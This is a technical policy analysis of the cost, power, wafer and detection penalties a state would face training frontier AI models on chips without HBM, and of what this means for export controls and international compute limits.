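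No company sells a large LPDDR chip for training, so this estimate uses Intel's Crescent Island as a stand-in. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* lists 1.3 PFLOP/s at 8 bits and 1.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Mohan and Jiang (2026), in *Crescent Island*, list 350 watts and 160 gigabytes of memory for Intel's own card. The 1.3 PFLOP/s is probably a dense rating. The chip has 1.6 times as many cores as Intel's B580 graphics card, with matrix units four times as deep. Scaling up the B580's 233 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives about 1.5 PFLOP/s, and a slightly slower clock would reduce that to 1.3. The estimate assumes that the chip runs at half its 8-bit speed, or 650 TFLOP/s, at 16 bits.

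At an equal MFU of 40%, counting only the power of the chips:

| Chip | Peak × 40% (TFLOP/s) | Chips | Watts each | Chip power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (HBM) | 989.5 × 0.40 = 396 | 146,000 | 700 | 102 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (GDDR7) | 503.8 × 0.40 = 202 | 287,000 | 600 | 172 |
| RTX 5090 (GDDR7) | 209.5 × 0.40 = 84 | 691,000 | 575 | 397 |
| Crescent Island (LPDDR5X) | 650 × 0.40 = 260 | 223,000 | 350 | 78 |
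| CS-3 (SRAM) | 15,625 × 0.40 = 6,250 | 9,260 | 25,000 | 231 |

The RTX 5090 can be ruled out at this point because, at its expected 24% MFU in a frontier cluster, the run would need 1.15 million cards and the whole site would need almost 1.5 gigawatts.

### From 40% to a realistic MFU

**Bandwidth.** The example layer from the bandwidth estimate does 42.9 trillion FLOP and moves 8.7 gigabytes in operations limited by memory bandwidth. Crescent Island takes 66.0 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 5.8 milliseconds for these memory transfers, which add 8.8% to the time. They add 4.2% on the H200 and 5.7% on the RTX PRO 6000. Relative to the H200, this lowers MFU by a factor of 1.044 on Crescent Island and 1.015 on the RTX PRO 6000. The CS-3 has no bandwidth penalty.

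For the RTX PRO 6000, pipeline idle time and traffic between experts reduce MFU to 26–34%, with a central estimate of 30%.

The same method works for Crescent Island. Eight cards hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for two 400-gigabyte layers of the 10-trillion-parameter example model and their activations, so the pipeline has 50 stages. Each expert needs about 430 tokens to keep this chip busy, which means micro-batches of 6,200 tokens and only 83 of them per copy of the model. The pipeline bubble is 23% with interleaving and 37% without, compared with 11% for the H200s. Expert traffic over PCIe adds 12% to 25% to each step, compared with 2% over NVLink:

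best case: 38.3% × (0.77 ÷ 0.89) × (1.02 ÷ 1.12) = 30%

worst case: 38.3% × (0.63 ÷ 0.89) × (1.02 ÷ 1.25) = 22%

The CS-3 has no pipeline, but a batch of 300 million tokens is too small to hide the time it takes to deliver weights during the forward pass. Extra wafers speed up only the backward pass, so meeting the deadline takes 17% more wafers. This estimate assumes a dense model, not the mixture of experts used for the other clusters.

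**Failures.** In the central case, each HBM-free cluster loses 5% more of its time to failures than the H200 cluster does.

| MFU after each correction | RTX PRO 6000 | Crescent Island | CS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Bandwidth | 39.4% | 38.3% | 40% |
| Splitting and traffic | 30% | 26% | 34% |
| Failures | 28% | 25% | 32% |
| Central value | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Range | 20% to 35% | 18% to 30% | 20% to 40% |

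The CS-3's central value is the midpoint of its range. The upper end, 40%, requires a batch of at least 386 million tokens.

### Power and price for each chip

A server's host equipment adds 125 watts per chip. Links and network adapters add 87.5 watts for an H200 and 12.5 for either PCIe card. Fans and power-supply losses add 20%, network switches add 98 or 49 watts per chip, and cooling and the building multiply the total by 1.4:

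H200: 1.4 × [1.2 × (700 + 125 + 87.5) + 98] = 1,670 watts

RTX PRO 6000: 1.4 × [1.2 × (600 + 125 + 12.5) + 49] = 1,308 watts

Crescent Island: 1.4 × [1.2 × (350 + 125 + 12.5) + 49] = 888 watts

CS-3: 1.4 × 1.1 × 25,000 = 38,500 watts

The 1.1 for the CS-3 is an assumed allowance for the servers that store its weights and the network that delivers them.

Energy is the same figure without the 1.4, multiplied by 0.75 for average load, 1.2 for average cooling and 2,400 hours. An RTX PRO 6000 uses 0.934 kilowatts × 0.75 × 1.2 × 2,400 hours, or about 2,020 kilowatt-hours. For the CS-3, the load factor is 0.9 instead of 0.75 because its idle power is high.

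All prices are on the purchase basis. Crescent Island's price of $15,000 is a guess. It assumes that a chip like this, with $2,720 of memory, would cost about $3,900 to make and would sell at the RTX PRO 6000's markup of about four times. The CS-3's price of $1.5 million is also an assumption, based on press reports that a cluster of 64 of the previous model cost about $100 million in 2023.

| Dollars per chip | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | Crescent Island | CS-3 |
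|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 42,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Share of server and network | 14,000 | 9,750 | 9,750 | included |
| Building, at $12 per watt of computing power | 14,300 | 11,200 | 7,600 | 330,000 |
| Electricity for 100 days, at 8 cents | 206 | 161 | 110 | 5,700 |
| Cost of one run | 4,370 | 1,910 | 1,980 | 116,000 |

The last row charges the run 6.85% of the equipment, 2.28% of the building and all of the electricity.

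### The result

Multiplying by the number of chips gives the totals. Each figure in brackets is a penalty ratio relative to the H200 cluster at 40% MFU, and the time ratio is 1 in every case.

| Cluster and penalty | MFU | Chips | Peak megawatts | Gigawatt-hours | Cluster (billion dollars) | Run (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 40% | 146,000 | 244 | 376 | 10.3 | 638 |
| RTX PRO 6000, low | 35% | 328,000 (2.2) | 429 (1.8) | 662 (1.8) | 10.8 (1.1) | 626 (1.0) |
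| RTX PRO 6000, central | 28% | 410,000 (2.8) | 536 (2.2) | 827 (2.2) | 13.5 (1.3) | 782 (1.2) |
| RTX PRO 6000, high | 20% | 574,000 (3.9) | 750 (3.1) | 1,158 (3.1) | 18.9 (1.8) | 1,095 (1.7) |
| Crescent Island, low | 30% | 297,000 (2.0) | 263 (1.1) | 406 (1.1) | 9.6 (0.9) | 587 (0.9) |
| Crescent Island, central | 25% | 356,000 (2.4) | 316 (1.3) | 488 (1.3) | 11.5 (1.1) | 704 (1.1) |
| Crescent Island, high | 18% | 495,000 (3.4) | 439 (1.8) | 677 (1.8) | 16.0 (1.6) | 978 (1.5) |
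| CS-3, low | 40% | 9,260 | 356 (1.5) | 660 (1.8) | 16.9 (1.6) | 1,074 (1.7) |
| CS-3, central | 30% | 12,300 | 475 (1.9) | 880 (2.3) | 22.6 (2.2) | 1,432 (2.2) |
| CS-3, high | 20% | 18,500 | 713 (2.9) | 1,320 (3.5) | 33.9 (3.3) | 2,148 (3.4) |

The RTX PRO 6000's chip ratio of 2.8 comes mostly from its slower processor, which accounts for a factor of 1.96. Splitting and traffic contribute a factor of 1.31, failures 1.05, and memory bandwidth 1.015.

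Crescent Island comes out surprisingly well, but its rows are the least reliable. It needs 0.54 watts per TFLOP/s, compared with 0.71 for the H200 and 0.48 for the GB200, so its low power ratio reflects a newer processor design more than its memory. Intel published the card's 350-watt limit in August and its speed in October, and the card may not sustain that speed within that limit. Nobody has reported training a large model on it.

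### Doubling the run to 1e27 FLOP

The ratios stay nearly the same if the batch can double too. If it has to stay at 300 million tokens, each copy of the model gets half as many micro-batches and the bubbles grow. The H200s then fall to about 36% MFU and the RTX PRO 6000s to about 22%, allowing for a 7% loss to extra failures:

H200: 115.7 million ÷ (989.5 × 0.36) = 325,000 chips, 543 megawatts

RTX PRO 6000: 115.7 million ÷ (503.8 × 0.22) = 1,044,000 chips, 1,366 megawatts

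The chip ratio rises from 2.8 to 3.2 and the power ratio from 2.2 to 2.5. Crescent Island's chip ratio rises from 2.4 to 2.9.

The CS-3 can't meet the deadline at all. Every wafer has to receive all the weights twice per step, which sets a minimum length for the run however many wafers take part:

shortest run = 2 × training compute ÷ (3 × batch × connection bandwidth)

A connection of 150 gigabytes per second sets a minimum training time of 86 days for a run of 5e26 FLOP and 171 days for a run of 1e27 FLOP. The CS-4's connection is twice as fast, which cuts the minimum for the larger run to 86 days.

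### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, one input changes at a time for the RTX PRO 6000 cluster. The central ratios are 2.2 for power and 1.2 for the cost of the run.

| Input | Range | Power ratio | Money ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM-free chip | Purpose-built 4 nm GDDR7 chip to RTX 5090 | 1.4 to 6.0 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| MFU of the GDDR cluster | 35% to 20% | 1.8 to 3.1 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| MFU of the H200 cluster | 30% to 50% | 1.6 to 2.7 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
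| Baseline chip | H200 to GB200 | 2.2 to 3.2 | – |
| Price of an H200 server | $510,000 to $310,000 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Server, network and cooling power | Sum of parts to Epoch AI's multiple | 2.2 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Electricity price | 8 to 16 cents | 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Share of time on rollouts | 0 to 60% | 2.2 to 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GDDR7 price | $5 to $20 per gigabyte | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost ratio for the purpose-built chip compares production costs on both sides. The two MFUs partly cancel because a model that is hard to split slows both clusters.

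Rollouts barely matter for the RTX PRO 6000, because its training penalty of 2.8 is about as large as its bandwidth disadvantage of 2.7. For Crescent Island, a 60% rollout share would raise the chip ratio from 2.4 to 2.9.

The $5 per gigabyte for GDDR7 comes from *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), which puts HBM3E at about $15 per gigabyte and GDDR at about a third of that. This was roughly right before DRAM prices rose, and may be again. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) predicts that HBM will resume getting more expensive relative to ordinary DRAM in the long term. Even so, the difference is only about 4% of the cost of the GDDR cluster.

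Energy per bit has even less effect. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a tool that models the energy use of language models, assumes that GDDR7 takes 5.4 pJ per bit more than the A100's HBM, over twice the difference assumed earlier. This would add at most 29 gigawatt-hours over the whole run, or about 3% of what the GDDR cluster uses.

The table omits memory capacity, but capacity still matters because it affects the MFU. When Karfakis and colleagues doubled the memory of 64 simulated A100s training a 70-billion-parameter model, energy use fell by 28%, but only with a new plan for splitting the model. Under the old plan, no hardware upgrade they tried saved more than 6%. LPDDR cards could also benefit from larger memory. Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, reports support for up to 480 gigabytes per card. With four layers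 on each server, the pipeline would shrink to 25 stages and the MFU could reach 34%, but the extra memory would cost about $5,400 per card before any markup.

### Fixed power or a fixed number of chips

A state may have a fixed amount of power or a fixed stock of chips, and needs to know how long the run will take:

days = training compute ÷ (chips × peak × MFU × 86,400)

With fixed power, the number of chips is the site's power divided by the watts per chip. At 1,308 watts per card, a 244-megawatt site can run about 187,000 RTX PRO 6000s (244 million ÷ 1,308).

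| Days for 5e26 FLOP | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | Crescent Island | CS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 megawatts | 100 | 220 (176 to 308) | 129 (108 to 180) | 195 (146 to 292) |
| 146,000 chips | 100 | 281 (225 to 393) | 244 (203 to 338) | – |
| One 10-megawatt site | 2,440 | 5,360 | 3,160 | 4,750 |

The supply of advanced wafers is a more useful limit for the CS-3. With the 2,900 wafers that the H200 cluster needs, the run would take about 425 days on CS-3s.

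These times are somewhat pessimistic, because a smaller cluster gives each copy of the model more micro-batches. Recalculating the bubble for 187,000 RTX PRO 6000s raises their MFU to about 32% and shortens the run from 220 days to about 190, which is still long for a frontier run. Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow by 10% to 20% a year through 2030, so a 100-day run would grow to at most about 207 days by then.

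The bottom row of the table matters most for secrecy. A single site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need almost seven years to finish the run with H200s and nearly fifteen with RTX PRO 6000s.

### Errors that spoil these estimates

A money ratio far below one usually means the two prices are measured differently, as when the RTX 5090's cost of ownership is compared with the H200's rent. A ratio just below one, like Crescent Island's 0.9, can be genuine because Nvidia charges a high markup on the H200.

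If an estimate assumes an MFU above about 50% for a cluster of 100,000 or more PCIe cards, that figure probably comes from training a small model. Applying Puro-2B's 73% to the frontier run would reduce the number of RTX 5090s needed from 1.15 million to 378,000. Luo and colleagues do not apply this figure to a frontier run, and they warn that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for communication and memory.

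Counting a correction twice is harder to notice, because the answer still looks plausible. The 28% for the RTX PRO 6000 already includes the pipeline bubble, and subtracting a 33% bubble again would raise the count from 410,000 cards to about 612,000. An analyst makes the same mistake by halving the RTX 5090's 209.5 TFLOP/s, which already reflects Nvidia's limit, or by adding memory power to a chip's rated power, which already includes it. Applying the method to a measured cluster is a good test. For MEPipe's hardware, it should give about two RTX 4090s per A100.

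Estimates that treat an inference chip as a training chip tend to give an unusually low power ratio that no measured training run supports. Mohan and Jiang present Crescent Island as a GPU for agentic inference whose cards connect only through PCIe, and TechSpot calls it inference-only.

Specifications can also be badly wrong. TechSpot estimated Crescent Island's bandwidth at 684 gigabytes per second before Intel announced 1.5 terabytes per second. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) lists the WSE-3's bandwidth as just over 220 terabytes per second, about a hundredth of its rated 21,000. Patel and Singh illustrate the energy needed to move data with 1,300 to 2,600 pJ per 64-bit DRAM access, a figure from the era of 45 nm chips. At 2,600 pJ, the H200's memory would draw 1,560 watts at full bandwidth, more than twice the power limit for the whole chip.

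Some cost comparisons leave out buildings and power supply. Sun and colleagues, for example, calculate that 32 A100s would take about 24 years to repay their higher price over 64 RTX 4090s through lower electricity bills. But the RTX 4090s draw 16 kilowatts more. At $12 per watt, buildings and power supply for the extra load would cost $192,000, over half of the $360,000 difference in server prices.

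### Published estimates

There appears to be no published estimate of the cost and energy penalty for a frontier training run without HBM. The nearest is IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which draws on a literature review, expert interviews and simulations. It estimates that data-centre GPUs train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025, rising to five times as fast in 2035.

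The central estimate of 2.8 for the RTX PRO 6000 is close to that, but the PRO 6000 is a workstation card. The consumer RTX 5090 comes out at 7.9 per H200. The limit on 32-bit addition may be one reason for the gap. The H100's peak is 3.0 times the RTX 4090's without that limit and 6.0 times with it.

IAPS also finds consumer GPUs three to six times as cost-effective in theoretical performance. At its launch price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 fits that range, with 4.4 times the H200's peak speed per dollar. But with servers, electricity and a realistic MFU included, it costs about twice as much per useful FLOP as the H200.

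IFP made a similar cost comparison for the B30A, a smaller version of Nvidia's B300 proposed for export to China. It estimates that a B30A cluster would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. Both chips have HBM, so a penalty of this size can come just from using more, smaller chips. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) study the related question of how limits on speed and bandwidth affect chip design.

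Karfakis and colleagues compare the energy efficiency of HBM and GDDR7 for running a 235-billion-parameter model at equal bandwidth. HBM produces 12% to 15% more tokens per joule when each user needs a fast answer. When slower answers are acceptable, GDDR7 produces up to 2.3 times as many, because the comparison gives it 128 gigabytes of memory and HBM only 40. Equal bandwidth removes GDDR's main handicap, so these figures overstate how well a real GDDR7 card would do.

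They also simulated an A100-sized chip with faster, stacked DRAM in place of HBM. With the same processor technology, generation sped up by 85% but training by only 17%, which fits this estimate's small bandwidth penalty for training.

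## Could a determined state pay the penalty

The central estimate for a 5e26 FLOP run in 100 days is a cluster of 410,000 RTX PRO 6000s costing $13.5 billion, $3.2 billion more than the H200 cluster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the extra cost is about one month of one company's spending.

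China plans to spend far more than that. Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion* reports a plan to invest about $295 billion over five years in a national network of data centres, which must use at least 80% domestic hardware. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, gives $532 billion over the same length of time. Both figures come from small trade sites and may count different things. Even at the lower rate, China would spend the price of the GDDR cluster in less than three months.

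### Inefficiency that China already accepts

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, sells a system called CloudMatrix 384 that makes up for weak processors by using more of them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about a third as fast as Nvidia's GPU, but the system connects 384 of them, against Nvidia's 72. The Huawei system reaches 300 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, nearly double the Nvidia rack's speed.

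Huawei's CloudMatrix384 takes up 16 racks, four of them filled with switches, and needs 6,912 optical transceivers because copper cables can't reach across that many racks. Each server of eight processors also has four CPUs and seven switch chips, according to Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's, or 2.5 times as much per FLOP. Nvidia announced a similar 256-GPU design in 2022 and dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

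Against the same GB200 baseline, the GDDR cluster has a power ratio of 3.2. Huawei's customers therefore already accept most of the power penalty that a state without HBM would face. The cause is different, though, because the 910C has HBM and the extra power goes to older processors and a larger network.

China made the same choice with its supercomputers. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* says that Tianhe-3 and OceanLight (the Sunway machine that ran BaGuaLu) use much more power than their American counterparts, though their full cost may be similar.

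In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill it.

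This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which they rank as the world's largest AI data centre by computing power. (Amazon's New Carlisle site draws slightly more power.) Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing power at 170 megawatts and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the site compares directly with the H200 cluster:

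| Per H100-equivalent | Horinger | Estimated H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, without cooling (kilowatts) | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Capital cost | $79,000 | $71,000 |

Horinger uses 1.8 times as much power for the same peak speed and costs about 12% more, although the two cost estimates rest on different assumptions. It could complete the 5e26 run in 180 days at 40% MFU, or in about 260 days at 28%. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, so a 100-day run would probably need several sites or a new one.

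### How many wafers the cluster would need

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't make the RTX PRO 6000's processor because the design needs TSMC's 4 nm process. About 70 of these 750-square-millimetre dies fit on a wafer. If 80% of them are usable, 410,000 cards require about 7,300 wafers.

China already makes a chip with similar specifications. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and does 1 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, so probably about 500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip roadmap concludes that the chip's memory is probably closer to LPDDR than to HBM, partly because a photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. Epoch also compares the chip to the RTX PRO 6000. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 in 2026, mainly for processing prompts.

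The 950PR has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The previous chip, the 910C, had two of about 665, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to raise yields. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip that has an assumed yield of 70%. At the same density of defects:

share of dies that work = 0.7^(area in square millimetres ÷ 137)

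The formula gives a yield of 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die and 12% for one of 800. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and 50 of them work, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. If 80% of the chips survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, a wafer produces about 20.

The 5e26 run would need about 413,000 950PRs at 28% MFU. The table compares them with the purpose-built 7 nm GDDR7 chip, which has a single 800-square-millimetre die and only 260 TFLOP/s:

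| Chip | Chips needed | Finished chips per wafer | Wafers | Months of output at 20,000 wafers a month | At 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 413,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Purpose-built 7 nm GDDR7 chip | 795,000 | 8 | 100,000 | 5 | 1.7 |

The two rates of output come from estimates that disagree widely. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and called their estimate conservative. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia report, puts output for all of China below 20,000 and reports a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* supports the lower figure, citing a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 for everything at 28 nm or better. Hua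 Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may add several thousand a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Even at the lowest of these rates, the run would use about a month of national output if Huawei's yields are as assumed. Other buyers also want that output. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. But KrASIA reports that central and local governments already help decide which companies get advanced wafers, so the state could put its own run first.

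Wafers would become a tighter limit as frontier runs grow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At 2.8 HBM-free chips per H100-equivalent, a state would need 7 million chips, or about 350,000 wafers of 950PRs. Producing them would take nearly a year and a half at 20,000 wafers a month, or three and a half months at the target of 100,000.

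### Memory, electricity and software

The 950PRs would carry 53 petabytes of LPDDR, and their servers would need another 77 petabytes of main memory. A DRAM wafer holds about 2,100 gigabytes if its dies are as dense as SK Hynix's DDR4 and 80% of its area becomes working memory, so the cluster would use about 62,000 wafers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would produce 257,000 wafers a month in 2026. The run would need about a quarter of one month's output.

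GDDR would be harder to get, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make essentially all GDDR7. A Chinese designer therefore has good reason to choose LPDDR, and CXMT's LPDDR is improving. China Daily's *CXMT to join front-runners with new chip* (2026) reports that the company has nearly finished validating its first LPDDR6 chip, and quotes an expert who thinks volume production could begin in the first half of 2027. The chip's planned speed is 12.8 gigabits per second per connection, a fifth higher than the fastest LPDDR5X.

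Electricity is an even smaller obstacle in China. The GDDR run would use 827 gigawatt-hours. China generated 10.6 million gigawatt-hours in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). At that rate, China would add the cluster's 536 megawatts about every 16 hours, though much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their rated output.

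Chinese companies are already building sites of the necessary size. Z.ai, an AI developer, has finished a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek plans a site of about the same size, which could open in late 2027 or early 2028. In other countries, the grid could delay a run. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

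Software is the least predictable constraint. According to Epoch AI's roadmap study, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, but predicts that developers will train on them at extra cost when they can't get Western ones.

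Chinese developers have since made progress. Z.ai built its new site to train its GLM models. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is true, the largest training run on domestic accelerators has used about an eighth as many chips as the GDDR cluster would. The engineers who know most about training on graphics cards may also be in China, since the Tsinghua groups behind MEPipe and Puro-2B work there.

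Poor software mainly lowers MFU, and the estimate already covers a range of MFU values. At 20% MFU instead of 28%, the run would take 580,000 950PRs and about 29,000 wafers. The range doesn't cover a run that never finishes, as happened to DeepSeek.

### Getting HBM instead

A state could also try to obtain HBM. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks before the US controls took effect, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

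Domestic production is only beginning, and estimates of it differ. In 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate is enough stacks for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, a version of the 950 that needs only four stacks. This output comes from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC.

AI Frontiers gives a much higher figure: 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. That arithmetic works only if a die here means a whole stack. With eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield, 7 million stacks make 610,000 chips, while 7 million single layers in stacks of eight would make only 77,000. Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and deducts production delays, so it is the better guide. It implies the following supply of Ascend chips for 2026:

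| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM, probably LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| HBM from the stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| HBM made in China | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. If the table is roughly right, chips without HBM make up over 40% of the computing power Huawei produces this year.

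The 5e26 run needs 146,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% MFU. The chips made with domestic HBM in 2026 could finish it in about 120 days, and the 910Cs in the second row could finish it in less than 50. China therefore doesn't need chips without HBM to complete one run of this size, as long as it prioritizes that run over other uses.

HBM controls have a much greater effect on China's total supply of computing power. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Adding ten times as much smuggled HBM would raise that to 11%, but it would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory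 makers, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

Huawei could avoid this limit by using LPDDR in more of its chips. Its published roadmap through 2029 includes no such plan, which suggests that it expects to have enough HBM or considers bandwidth too valuable to give up.

### Is the penalty too small to deter?

One argument is that the penalty is too small to deter a determined state. The graphics-card cluster costs about 1.3 times as much to build as the H200 cluster. One run's share of that cost, including electricity, is about 1.2 times as high, even though the run uses 2.2 times the energy. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. A state with a fixed number of chips loses a factor of 2.8 in compute if those chips lack HBM, and at that rate better algorithms make up the loss in 11 months. The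 penalty would therefore hardly deter a state that only wants a model as capable as last year's best.

But the frontier moves during those 11 months. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state that expanded its hardware as fast as the frontier developers do would stay about five months behind, because frontier training compute grows fivefold a year on top of the gains from algorithms. A state that couldn't expand that fast would fall further behind each year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is in this position, since the best American chips are about five times as powerful as its own and are expected to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Much of that gap comes from controls on chipmaking equipment and would remain even if China had all the HBM it wanted.

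Patel, Kourabi and colleagues raise a second objection to the idea that the penalty is small. They consider GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for leading models that use modern reinforcement learning, or for serving models at large scale. The rollout estimates partly support this view. The 950PR has a third of the H200's bandwidth, so it would take about three times as long to generate the same answers when memory bandwidth is the limit.

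A state with some HBM can avoid most of that loss by reserving it for rollouts, which occupy about 58,000 H200s in the baseline if they take 40% of the time. Matching the bandwidth of those H200s takes about 70,000 950DTs, less than a third of what Epoch AI expects China to make with domestic HBM in 2026. Huawei divides its range in a similar way, with the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for writing answers. A state with no HBM could not do this, and the lack of HBM would also slow every use of the finished model.

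Using GDDR wouldn't change whether outsiders found a frontier-scale cluster, even though a larger site is easier to notice. The GDDR cluster would draw 536 megawatts and the H200 cluster 244, while Cottier and Bye could follow the construction of single buildings at Horinger that use about 40. The risk of being found would also deter a state only if it had promised not to build such a site or expected someone to act on the discovery.

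The scarcity of wafers is a more serious problem. A state that uses wafers for HBM-free training chips can't use them for phones, for running models or for the other companies waiting for SMIC. If memory is scarcer than logic, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues found in 2025, the state gives up little, because some of the processors it could otherwise make from those wafers would have no memory to go with them. Epoch AI expects the constraint to shift from HBM towards the speed of each chip by 2028, and the state would then give up more by using wafers for HBM-free chips.

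On balance, the penalty is too small to stop a large state from doing one training run that it badly wants, but it would matter to a state that wants to stay at the frontier, run many experiments and serve the resulting models to millions of people.

### What an agreement on HBM alone could enforce

Published proposals for international limits on training differ a thousandfold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes banning training runs above 1e24 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a cap of 1e27. Two existing laws set thresholds between these limits but do not ban training above them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 1e25, and California's SB 53 defines frontier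 models as those above 1e26.

The table shows the smallest cluster that could reach each limit in 100 days. For RTX PRO 6000s, it uses 35% MFU in the first two rows and 28% in the others, because small clusters lose less time to communication and failures.

| Compute limit (FLOP) | H200s | RTX PRO 6000s | Peak power of the RTX site (megawatts) | Cost of the RTX cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 290 | 660 | 0.9 | $22 million |
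| 1e25 | 2,900 | 6,600 | 8.6 | $220 million |
| 1e26 | 29,000 | 82,000 | 107 | $2.7 billion |
| 1e27 | 292,000 | 820,000 | 1,070 | $27 billion |

At a limit of 1e24 FLOP, an agreement that tracked only HBM would have almost no effect, because fewer than 100 servers of graphics cards could reach the limit, and many companies and universities could afford them. At 1e25, nearly any government could still afford the cluster. Both clusters would also draw less than the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centres, so inspectors would have to count chips, including graphics cards.

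The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, whatever memory the chips use. Measured by peak speed, that threshold equals four servers of RTX PRO 6000s.

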